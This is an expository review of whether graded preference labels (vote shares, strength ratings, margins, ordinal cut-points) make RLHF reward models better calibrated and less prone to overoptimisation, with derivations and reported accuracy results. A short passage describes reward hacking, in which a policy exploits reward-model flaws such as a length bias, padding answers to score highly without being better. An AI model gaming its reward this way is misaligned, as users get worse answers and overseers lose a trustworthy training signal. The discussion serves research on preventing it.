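# Does graded supervision make reward models better calibrated and harder to overoptimise? The evidence

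## Reward models, graded labels and the two claims made for them

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model towards responses people prefer. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many annotation projects also ask how much better the chosen response is, or show the same pair to several people and count the votes. Graded supervision means any training signal that carries this extra information.

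People who train language models care about two claims for graded supervision. The first is that grading improves calibration, so that the reward model's scores correspond to how often people prefer one response to another. The second is that grading makes the reward model harder to overoptimise, so that a language model can train against it for longer before its responses stop improving.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

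The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a finished response into one number. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers built the reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. They reasoned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations.

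An assumption about human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the comparisons. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) is about 0.75, so the scores imply that about three people in four would choose A. Equal scores imply an even split, and a difference of 2.2 in A's favour implies that about nine in ten would choose A. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own.

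Training uses the formula to fit the scores to the annotators' choices. For each pair, the software computes the probability of the annotator's choice under the current scores, then adjusts the model's weights to raise the logarithm of that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. In the standard version each pair carries a hard label, which records only the winner, so a pair over which the annotator hesitated enters the calculation in the same form as a pair in which one response was useless.

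In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the model being trained to produce high-scoring responses. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert describes running a frozen copy of the starting model alongside the policy. The algorithm subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from that copy. Best-of-n is a cruder way to use a reward model, without changing the policy's weights. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

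### Three kinds of graded label

The phrase "graded label" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is how strongly a single annotator says they prefer one response. Meta's annotators, for instance, had to mark their chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The second is vote share, the fraction of several annotators who preferred a given response. The third is the difference between the scores a separate model gives the two responses, with no people involved at the moment of labelling.

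Researchers do not always use graded labels, even when a model can easily supply them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators. This gave them a score difference for every pair, but they trained their smaller reward models on hard labels, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. They had also tried choosing the winner at random according to the model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

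The three can differ widely, as in this invented example. A user asks how to descale a kettle. Response A gives the vinegar method in three lines, and response B gives the same method after a paragraph on the chemistry of limescale. Ten people compare them on a scale where "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" counts as 3.

If all ten people find A slightly better, the vote share for A is 100% and the average strength is 1.0, the lowest grade available. Suppose that on a different panel, six people call A much better because they want to get on with the task, and four who enjoyed the chemistry call B slightly better. The vote share for A drops to 60%, but the average strength rises to 1.4, or (6 × 3 − 4 × 1) / 10. The first panel's preference is therefore firmer by vote share but weaker by average strength. A separate reward model would return the same score difference in both cases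 because it scores only the texts, and if it had learned to favour long answers, it would score B higher.

The choice between these quantities changes what the reward model has to learn. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% vote share corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, and a unanimous vote corresponds to no finite difference. Some methods nevertheless treat strength as if it were a vote share. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that converts four strength levels into soft labels (training labels between 0 and 1), such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. "Slightly better" then becomes 0.75, a reward difference of 1.1, even for a pair where every annotator agrees on which response is better. The 0.75 does not come from counting annotators' votes, and Afsharrad and colleagues call the assignment arbitrary.

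Datasets can blend the two human signals, strength of preference and division of opinion, before training starts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to rate how strongly they preferred one response in each pair. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. Two votes of "slightly better" for one response and one for the other give an average that rounds to zero, and the team dropped such pairs from training. They also dropped pairs whose three closest ratings lay more than two points apart. Because the scale has no zero option, these two rules together remove every pair on which the three retained annotators disagreed about the winner. The remaining labels therefore record strength of preference but almost no information about division of opinion.

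There is some direct evidence that the signals are not interchangeable, so a result for one kind of graded label cannot stand in for a result about another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, using a method that ranks pairs by how firm the preference is. Ranking by agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Ranking by stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.414). The comparison is not quite clean, because stated strength came in only two levels and the method compared it only within each annotator's own work, which left fewer usable rankings.

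### What the two claims mean

A reward model is well calibrated if the preference probabilities it implies match how often people actually have those preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 1.1 implies that people will choose the higher-scoring response about 75% of the time. If the model gives that difference to a thousand pairs, it is well calibrated at that point if people choose the higher-scoring response in about 750 of them, overconfident if they do so in 600, and underconfident if they do so in 900. Calibration can be measured this way only if the formula can meaningfully convert the model's scores into probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models from a public leaderboard but left out two whose scores do not translate into preference probabilities because they were trained with a different method.

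Reward models trained on hard labels can still be well calibrated. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used hard labels alone and reports that a reward model for helpfulness was very well calibrated, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. This is probably because each person's choice works like a single draw from the population's preferences, and over many similar pairs the draws add up to a frequency. Kaufmann and colleagues accept that a Bradley-Terry model can learn something about preference strength in this way, but they consider this difficult when each comparison appears only once, as it typically does in large-scale RLHF. The case for graded labels therefore depends on what they add to the information that many hard labels already provide together. The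 kettle example suggests that graded labels could also make calibration worse. If ten out of ten people slightly prefer A, a calibrated probability is close to 1, and a soft label of 0.75 pulls the model away from it.

When a policy trains against a reward model's scores, the score being optimised is the proxy reward. The gold reward is a separate score or human judgement that researchers treat as the truth. Overoptimisation is further optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the gold reward rose at first, then declined as the policy moved further from its starting point. Some authors define overoptimisation more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only for the stretch in which a rising proxy reward strictly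 lowers the true reward.

Many papers use "reward hacking" and "overoptimisation" interchangeably. It is more useful to keep "reward hacking" for the policy's behaviour, when the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model to score highly without being better. For example, if the reward model overvalues length, the policy may learn to pad its answers. "Overoptimisation" then refers to the effect of this behaviour on the two reward curves.

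Most published comparisons of reward models report ranking accuracy, not calibration or resistance to overoptimisation. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the annotator's choice higher. It depends only on the sign of each reward difference, so a model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. For example, doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but a difference of 1.1 becomes 2.2 and the implied probability rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

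Better calibration does not necessarily make a reward model harder to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues used hard labels, which left their reward models miscalibrated, and they corrected this afterwards by rescaling the scores. As they noted, rescaling has no effect on best-of-n, since the highest-scoring response remains the highest. The selected responses were identical, so their gold reward was unchanged. If graded labels only fix the scale of the scores, they may improve calibration without reducing overoptimisation, at least under best-of-n.

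Accuracy is also a weak guide to overoptimisation, for a different reason. It is an average over the collected pairs, but optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, where few pairs exist. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, accuracy fell on pairs in which both responses scored highly. The same researchers trusted their calibration results only within the range of scores they had tested, and reported significant failures of robustness as training pushed scores much higher. Meta's team collected new comparisons every week because reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly when the policy's output changes.

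Accuracy still matters. *Llama 2* states that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Gao and colleagues tested a related idea, that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, and found some weak evidence for it. But loss depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their sign, while accuracy depends only on their sign, so this finding does not transfer straightforwardly to accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour, and a case for graded supervision particularly needs evidence on the last two.

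### Who collects strength labels, and what they cost

Developers have recorded preference strength since the early days of RLHF for chat assistants, but have often discarded most of that information. Anthropic's 2022 interface let annotators rate the strength of each preference, but the researchers used the ratings only to drop the weakest comparisons and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. In 2023, Meta collected over a million comparisons with strength ratings and used the ratings in a margin loss, which trains the model to score the winner above the loser by a set amount. The ratings were informative, since the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* picked the annotators' choice in 80.7% of "significantly better" test pairs from its own domain, against 54.7% of pairs in the lowest category. Yet Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, according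 to Lambert, who adds that the most common practice is still to reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the main openly available source of such data. The 2024 release yielded 7,118 usable pairs, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 40,476 pairs with more than 6,400 annotators. Strength ratings were inconsistent in both releases. In the 2024 data, raw agreement between annotators on direction and strength was only 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.878 after outliers and contested pairs were filtered out. In the 2025 data, the subsets from one contractor cluster around a clear "better" in either direction, whereas the subset from another clusters around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors train their staff differently or that some prompts were easier. Either way, "better"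 does not represent the same strength of preference across workforces.

Annotation is expensive, and the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract at about 500,000 US dollars. A strength rating adds some effort to every comparison, and a vote share requires several people to read each pair. Meta chose simple comparisons over other schemes mainly to get a wider variety of prompts for its effort. A team that pays five people to read one pair could instead pay them to read five different pairs, so one vote share from five people should be compared with five hard labels.

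## What each loss function teaches the reward model

A loss function's effect on calibration is easiest to see with a single pair of responses, A and B. Let D be the reward difference r_A − r_B, and let p be the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines p this way and estimates it by the fraction of n sampled annotators who chose A. The reward model is calibrated on the pair if σ(D) = p. For each loss, we can find the D that minimises the average loss over many annotators and check whether σ(D) = p there.

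A real reward model cannot fit D separately for each pair, because the differences have to add up. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the calibrated differences are both 1.1, so the difference between A and C must be 2.2, which implies that 90% prefer A to C. If only 80% actually do, no set of scores fits all three pairs. Halpern and colleagues avoid this limit by training several reward functions and matching p to the share of them that favour A. With a single reward function, the loss pulls D towards the optimum for each pair, but D may not reach it.

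### Hard labels and vote shares

The standard loss for a hard label is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

An annotator chooses A with probability p, which gives a loss of −log σ(D), and chooses B with probability 1 − p, which gives −log σ(−D). The expected loss is therefore

$$-p \log \sigma(D) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-D)$$

The slope of this expression with respect to D is σ(D) − p. Training therefore raises D when σ(D) is below p and lowers it when σ(D) is above p, so the minimum is at σ(D) = p, or D = log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.75, D is about 1.1. Training on hard labels from individual people therefore already pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities, which fits Anthropic's 2022 finding that a reward model trained only on hard labels was well calibrated.

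With a soft label q, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -q \log \sigma(D) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-D)$$

By the same calculation, the loss is smallest at σ(D) = q. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of p, such as the average of several sampled votes. Averaged over many panels, the vote share equals p, so the optimum is the same as for hard labels.

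The two losses match even for a single panel. If three of four voters choose A, the four hard-label losses add up to exactly four times the soft-label loss with q = 0.75, whatever the value of D. Training on the four votes separately therefore minimises the same function as training on one label of 0.75, apart from a constant factor. A vote-share label can do better only if the hard-label run discarded some of the votes, or if the two runs differed in some other way, such as the number of updates.

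Mistaken votes affect both losses equally. If one vote in ten flips by accident, a true 75% preference for A produces votes for A 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and both losses train the reward model to predict 0.70.

Many projects discard votes by recording only the majority's choice. If A is always labelled the winner of a pair, the expected loss is −log σ(D), which keeps falling as D grows, so no finite D minimises it. But the model sees many similar pairs, and some panels prefer the other response, which limits D. If 75% of the population prefers A-like responses and each pair goes to a fresh panel of three, the majority picks the A-like response 84% of the time, so training pushes the predicted probability towards 0.84 rather than 0.75. With panels of five, it pushes towards 0.90. Paying for more votes per pair therefore makes calibration worse if the project keeps only the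 winner.

A single vote on a single pair has the same problem, because no opposing vote stops D from growing. The calibrated optimum exists only because the model treats the pair like others where people voted differently. A model that trains long enough to memorise individual pairs loses this protection. *Llama 2* trained its reward models for one pass over the data because longer training could overfit, and Wang and colleagues saw much higher validation loss after more than one pass. A label of 0.75 gives D a finite optimum even on a memorised pair, and so do four separate votes that split three to one. Having several votes per pair is therefore an advantage whether or not they are combined into a soft label.

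### When a finer scale helps

Most strength ratings come from one person at a time, so they are not vote shares. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, set out a condition under which such ratings can still go into the soft-label loss. They give each grade a numerical value Z between 0 and 1 and assume that, for every prompt x and every pair of responses,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, A, B] = p$$

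The annotators' labels must average to p, though any one label may be far from it. For example, suppose p is 0.8 and annotators can answer "A is better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "B is better" (0). The condition holds if 60% answer "A is better" and 40% answer "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends on Z only through its average. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that any two grading scales satisfying the condition give every reward model the same expected loss. Both scales therefore have the same optimum, so with unlimited data a five-point scale would lead to the same reward model as a two-point scale.

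The type of label changes the noise in a finite dataset. The slope of the loss for one label is σ(D) − Z, so any randomness in the label goes directly into the training update. With p = 0.8, the variance is 0.16 for a two-point label, 0.06 for the three-point example above, and 0.032 for the average of five independent votes. A label that recorded p itself would have no variance.

Liu and colleagues express this advantage through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting model in a class can match random noise:

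$$\text{Rad}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \, \ell(Z_i, h_i)\right]$$

Here h ranges over the possible reward models, h_i is a model's prediction for pair i, ℓ is the loss, and each ε_i is +1 or −1 at random. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that the loss on the training pairs will resemble the loss on new ones. If both scales satisfy the condition, then

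$$\text{Rad}_n(\text{exact } p) \le \text{Rad}_n(\text{graded}) \le \text{Rad}_n(\text{binary})$$

A graded label equals the average of the binary labels that could have replaced it, so its loss is the average of their losses. A model's best match to noise under the averaged loss is never better than the average of its best matches under each set of binary labels separately.

The theorem does not give the size of the gain, and it compares datasets with equal numbers of pairs. This is fair for strength ratings, because one annotator can give both the vote and the rating, but not for vote shares, which need several annotators per pair.

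The theorem also doesn't guarantee calibration, because it covers the hinge loss, max(0, C − (r_winner − r_loser)), which falls to zero once the winner leads by a set amount C. For any preference probability p strictly between 0.5 and 1, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the reward difference D equals C, so a 55% preference and a 95% preference get the same reward difference. Finer labels reduce the noise around this optimum, but the optimum still depends only on which response is preferred, not on how strongly.

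The unbiasedness condition is also stricter than the usual assumption about binary labels, although Liu and colleagues argue that it is not. Binary labels meet the condition automatically if annotators are a random sample and report their own preferences, because p is the share who choose A. With graded labels, the condition also depends on how annotators use words. The unanimous kettle panel fails it if "slightly better" has the value 0.75, since p is 1.

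Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would give the label a definite meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's preferences instead of stating their own. Whether they can do that accurately is an empirical question.

Their framework does give a good reason to keep ties. In the three-point example, the labels average 0.8 with ties included. If a project drops the 40% of answers marked "same", every remaining label favours A, and D has no finite optimum.

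The same analysis applies when a separate model supplies the labels. A large reward model's implied probability is less noisy than a vote sampled from that probability. But if the large model is wrong about p, the smaller model learns the error, and more data will not remove it. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. They add that the large model usually leans towards the labels it was trained on. If it has memorised them, it returns the original hard labels.

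### Margins

The margin loss from *Llama 2* subtracts a number m from the reward difference before applying the logistic function:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$$

The margin depends on the strength rating. Meta tried one version with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Lambert gives a variant for data in which annotators score each response separately. The margin is then the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 2 produce a margin of 3.

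Consider first a constant margin. The expected loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(D - m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-D - m)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives p σ(m − D) = (1 − p) σ(m + D). With u = e^D and a = e^m, the two logistic terms become a/(a + u) and au/(1 + au), and the equation simplifies to

$$(1-p)u^2 + (1-2p)au - p = 0$$

With no margin, a = 1 and the positive solution is u = p/(1 − p), the calibrated answer. Now take p = 0.75 and m = 1, so a is about 2.72. Multiplying through by 4 gives u² − 5.44u − 3 = 0, and the positive root is about 5.94. The implied probability is u/(1 + u), or about 0.86. With m = 3, a is about 20.1, the root is about 40.2, and the implied probability is about 0.98. Other values follow the same pattern:

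| True preference for A | No margin | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The margin makes the reward model overconfident on every pair except those where preferences are evenly split, and more data does not correct this. With a margin of 3, a 60% preference becomes an implied 91%, while a 90% preference rises only to 99%. Consistent with this, *Llama 2* reports that the margin pushed reward scores towards two separate clusters, especially when the margin was large.

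A constant margin does limited damage because it keeps the pairs in order and anyone who knows m can undo it. Solving the same equation for p gives

$$p = \frac{u^2 + au}{u^2 + 2au + 1}$$

With u = 5.94 and a = 2.72, the formula returns 0.75. Margins that vary with the strength rating have no such correction. Two pairs with the same vote share can have different reward differences because people felt more strongly about one of them, and the scores alone do not show which.

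*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a continuous version, in which each pair's margin is based on an estimate of its preference strength, and combines it with soft labels. If the margin appears in both terms of the soft-label loss, the optimum is the one in the table with q in place of p. The soft label keeps D finite, but the margin still pushes D above the calibrated value.

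### Weighting by strength

Wang and colleagues moved the strength rating outside the logarithm to produce the scaled loss:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

Weighting the loss by 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" pairs is equivalent to showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. Unlike the margin loss, the weighted loss does not require the reward difference to reach a particular size.

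The difference shows in how hard each loss pushes D upwards on a pair whose winner is "much better", so m = 3. The figures below are the size of the slope at several values of D, counted in the winner's favour:

| Current D | Hard label | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 (right, small lead) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 (right, large lead) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
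| 5 (right, very large lead) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The scaled loss pushes harder mainly to correct mistakes, whereas the margin loss pushes harder mainly to widen leads that are already correct. Wang and colleagues make a similar point by comparing the sizes of the losses. For a correct lead of 1 with m = 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They suggest that the high margin loss could push the model away from correct predictions. This cannot happen on the pair itself, because the margin loss always pushes the winner's lead upwards, but it could happen indirectly if widening one lead changed weights that other pairs depend on.

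They also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotation errors, because people make more mistakes on close pairs, which get the lowest weight. That is plausible for errors, but the loss also gives less weight to genuine disagreement.

Weighting votes by strength of preference can harm calibration. Suppose four annotators vote separately on one pair. Three slightly prefer A, with a weight of 1 each, and one much prefers B, with a weight of 3. The total weight is 3 on each side, so the expected loss is lowest at σ(D) = 3/6 = 0.5. The reward model learns to score the two responses equally, although A's vote share is 0.75.

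In general, let s_A be the average weight among people who prefer A and s_B the average weight among people who prefer B. Then the optimum is

$$D = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

The scaled loss is calibrated on pairs where both sides feel equally strongly. On other pairs, it shifts D towards the side that feels more strongly. With weights between 1 and 3, the shift is at most log 3 (about 1.1) in either direction, so a true preference of 75% can appear as anything from 50% to 90%.

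Some developers may want this tilt. If three people barely notice a difference and the fourth finds A unusable, equal scores are a defensible summary of how well the responses serve people. But σ(D) then no longer predicts how often people choose A.

Dropping weak comparisons is an extreme form of the same weighting, because it gives slight preferences a weight of zero. Of the four separate votes above, only the vote for B would remain, and training would push D towards minus infinity. Such filters are common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training its reward model.

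In the published HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on one combined label per pair, so this tilt could occur only across similar pairs. A single pair had no opposing vote to outweigh, and the weight could only change how quickly D grew.

### Converting strength into probability

Another approach gives each strength level a fixed soft label. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a scale of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which corresponds to reward differences of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. If each pair has a single label, training moves the reward differences towards exactly these values.

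Calibration then depends on whether the scale matches real vote shares. Suppose a project shows all the pairs labelled "slightly better" to a large new panel. If 75% of the panel agrees with the label on average, the value is right for those pairs. If 60% agrees, the reward model will be overconfident on them, and if 95% agrees, it will be underconfident. A project can check this by buying extra votes for a sample of pairs at each level. The result may differ between workforces, and probably would for the two HelpSteer3 contractors whose staff used "better" so differently.

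Matching the averages is not quite enough when the labels come from individual annotators. Suppose half of all pairs split 90–10 in favour of the first response and the other half split 10–90. Among pairs where one sampled annotator chose the first response, the average vote share for it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If votes for the first response are labelled 0.82 and votes for the second 0.18, the labels on a pair that splits 90–10 would average 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 0.76, and the model would be underconfident. Labels of 1 and 0 would average 0.90, which matches the actual split.

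The reason is that the loss already averages over annotators, so shrinking each vote towards the middle beforehand counts disagreement twice. When labels come from individuals, the scale has to meet Liu and colleagues' condition that the average over annotators equals p on each pair. When one label summarises a whole panel, matching the vote share at each level is enough to make the model right on average at that level.

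### Learned cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and fixed probabilities all rely on hand-chosen numbers, and that none comes from a model of how people assign grades. They instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that an annotator perceives the reward difference D plus random error, and reports the grade whose band contains the result. Training fits the boundaries between bands, called cut-points, together with the rewards.

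If a grade covers the band from l to h, its probability is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(h - D) - \sigma(l - D)$$

and the ordinal regression loss is −log P for the grade the annotator chose. Suppose the cut-points in A's favour are 0, 1 and 2, with their mirror images on B's side, and D is 1.1. The model then gives "A much better" a probability of 0.29, "A better" 0.24 and "A slightly better" 0.23. Before rounding, these add up to 0.75, which is σ(1.1). The remaining 0.25 is spread over the three grades in B's favour. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore contained in the ordinal model, which adds a prediction about strength.

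This example leaves out a middle band for ties because HelpSteer's annotators had to pick one response. The full model includes one, which changes the probabilities implied by the scores. With a tie band from −0.5 to 0.5 and D = 2, the model gives A a probability of 0.82, a tie 0.11 and B 0.08. Without the band, A's probability would be σ(2), or 0.88. Measuring the calibration of such a model therefore requires the cut-points as well as the rewards.

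The cut-points may be symmetric, so that "A much better" begins as far above zero as "B much better" begins below it. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that symmetry follows if people grade in the same way whichever response comes first. People do not always do so. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this either to a bias towards the response read last or to stronger models having written more of the second responses. Asymmetric cut-points could account for a bias from reading order, but there are twice as many to learn, and the symmetric version often performed better on benchmarks.

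When the cut-points are learned too, training can lower the loss just by scaling up the rewards and cut-points together. Suppose D is 1.5 on a pair whose correct band runs from 1 to 2. The probability of the correct grade is only 0.24, because the assumed error is wide compared with the band. If all the rewards and cut-points are multiplied by ten, D becomes 15, the band runs from 10 to 20, and the probability rises to 0.99, although the order of the responses and the predicted grades stay the same. Afsharrad and colleagues state the general result in Theorem 3.1. If every training example falls in its correct band, multiplying everything by a larger number always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best.

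To keep the cut-points from growing too large, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared cut-points. They report that the cut-points settled at stable values with a suitable penalty and grew without limit when there was none.

The theorem assumes that the model grades every training example correctly. This is impossible when votes on the same pair conflict, but a large model can come close when each pair has only one label. Ordinary hard labels have a similar weakness, because once every training pair is in the right order, doubling all the scores lowers the loss. Even with the penalty on cut-points, D can grow indefinitely on a pair that everyone calls "much better", because the top grade has no upper cut-point.

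The penalty affects calibration by changing the scale of the rewards. If λ is too large, it narrows the gaps between bands, which shrinks the reward differences and makes the model underconfident. The method replaces several hand-picked numbers with λ, which still has to be chosen well.

A more basic limitation is that the loss assumes the same spread of error on every pair, which ties how strongly people prefer a response to how much they agree. It therefore can't fit a pair where everyone finds A slightly better. With cut-points at 0, 1 and 2, the best D for that pair is 0.5, the middle of the "slightly better" band, which implies that only 62% of people prefer A. If annotators were more consistent across the dataset, the learned cut-points would be further apart. With cut-points at 0, 2 and 4, the implied figure for the same pair would be 73%. The model can learn how much people vary on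 average, but not how that variation differs between pairs.

### Predictions for calibration

The losses differ most clearly on pairs where strength and vote share point in different directions. The table gives the implied probability that people prefer A at the optimum of each loss, for three invented panels. The second and third are the two kettle panels. Margins and weights are 1, 2 and 3 for the three strength levels, and the ordinal cut-points are 0, 1 and 2. An entry of 1.00 means D grows without limit.

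| Loss | 3 slightly prefer A, 1 much prefers B | 6 much prefer A, 4 slightly prefer B | 10 slightly prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual vote share* | *0.75* | *0.60* | *1.00* |
| Hard label for each vote | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Vote-share soft label | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hard label for the majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Margin loss | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Scaled loss | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
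| Fixed strength-to-probability scale | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ordinal regression loss | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Only the losses that use every vote and nothing else recover the vote share on every panel. On the first panel, the margin and scaled losses err in opposite directions, even though they use the same three numbers. The lone dissenter's weight of 3 pulls the scaled loss's estimate down to 0.50. In the margin loss, the gradient from a single vote can't exceed 1 in size, so the dissenter's large margin makes little difference. The three smaller margins on the other side outweigh it, and the estimate ends up too high.

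If the theory is a good guide, reward models trained on individual votes should be roughly calibrated whether the votes enter as hard labels or as shares, though shares should stay better calibrated under long training. Majority labels and margins should produce overconfidence, more so with larger panels or larger margins. The scaled loss should show little error when averaged over many pairs if strong feelings are evenly distributed, but larger errors on pairs where the annotators on one side care more. A fixed probability scale should be accurate only to the extent that it matches real votes, and the ordinal model should do worst where annotators agree on a weak preference.

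Some of these errors are easier to repair than others. Dividing all the scores by a constant after training can remove much of the overconfidence that a uniform margin causes, because that error depends only on D. It cannot correct the scaled loss's error on the first panel, where the model has learned a difference of zero.

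## Ranking accuracy when the training pairs are the same

The most direct way to compare loss functions is to train reward models on the same prompts and responses and change only the loss. Researchers have done this for margins, weights, fixed soft labels and learned cut-points, but most report only ranking accuracy.

Accuracy cannot show whether calibration improved, but it is somewhat relevant to overoptimisation. A loss that changes accuracy has changed how the model ranks some responses, not just rescaled their scores, so it may also change which responses best-of-n selects. Better accuracy on the test pairs may not carry over to the high-scoring responses that a policy learns to produce. Unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret, because two reward models can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs.

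In theory, too, the differences should be small. With unlimited votes on a pair, most of the losses rank the two responses as the majority does, and those that use strength of preference can reverse the order only when the minority feels much more strongly. Most of any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the limits of real training, such as which pairs dominate the updates, how noisy the labels are and how soon the model overfits.

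### Margins at Meta

In 2023, Meta's researchers trained their helpfulness reward model with no margin, with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and with large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0). They tested the three versions on held-out comparisons from Meta's own annotators. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, by the strength of the annotator's preference:

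| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Either set of margins raised overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. The gain was largest on the clearest pairs, at 1.3 points with small margins and 1.6 with large ones. On the closest pairs, large margins gave slightly lower accuracy than no margin. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations. If ten batches went into the test, each overall figure would have a standard error of about half a point. The error in the difference between two models is smaller when both are tested on the same pairs, so the small overall gain may well be real.

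Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, which would make the first column the important one. This is plausible early in training, when some responses are much worse than others, but less obvious later, when a policy's answers to a prompt are all reasonable and the reward model must choose between close alternatives.

In the same experiment, the large margins that gave the best accuracy on clear pairs also distorted the reward scores most, splitting them into two clusters. The researchers recommended more work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift in the scores.

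Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because it saw diminishing improvements as the data grew. We would expect this if strength ratings mainly compensate for scarce data. Unbiased graded labels should also lose their advantage in a large dataset, although Liu and colleagues' theorem about these labels does not cover margins.

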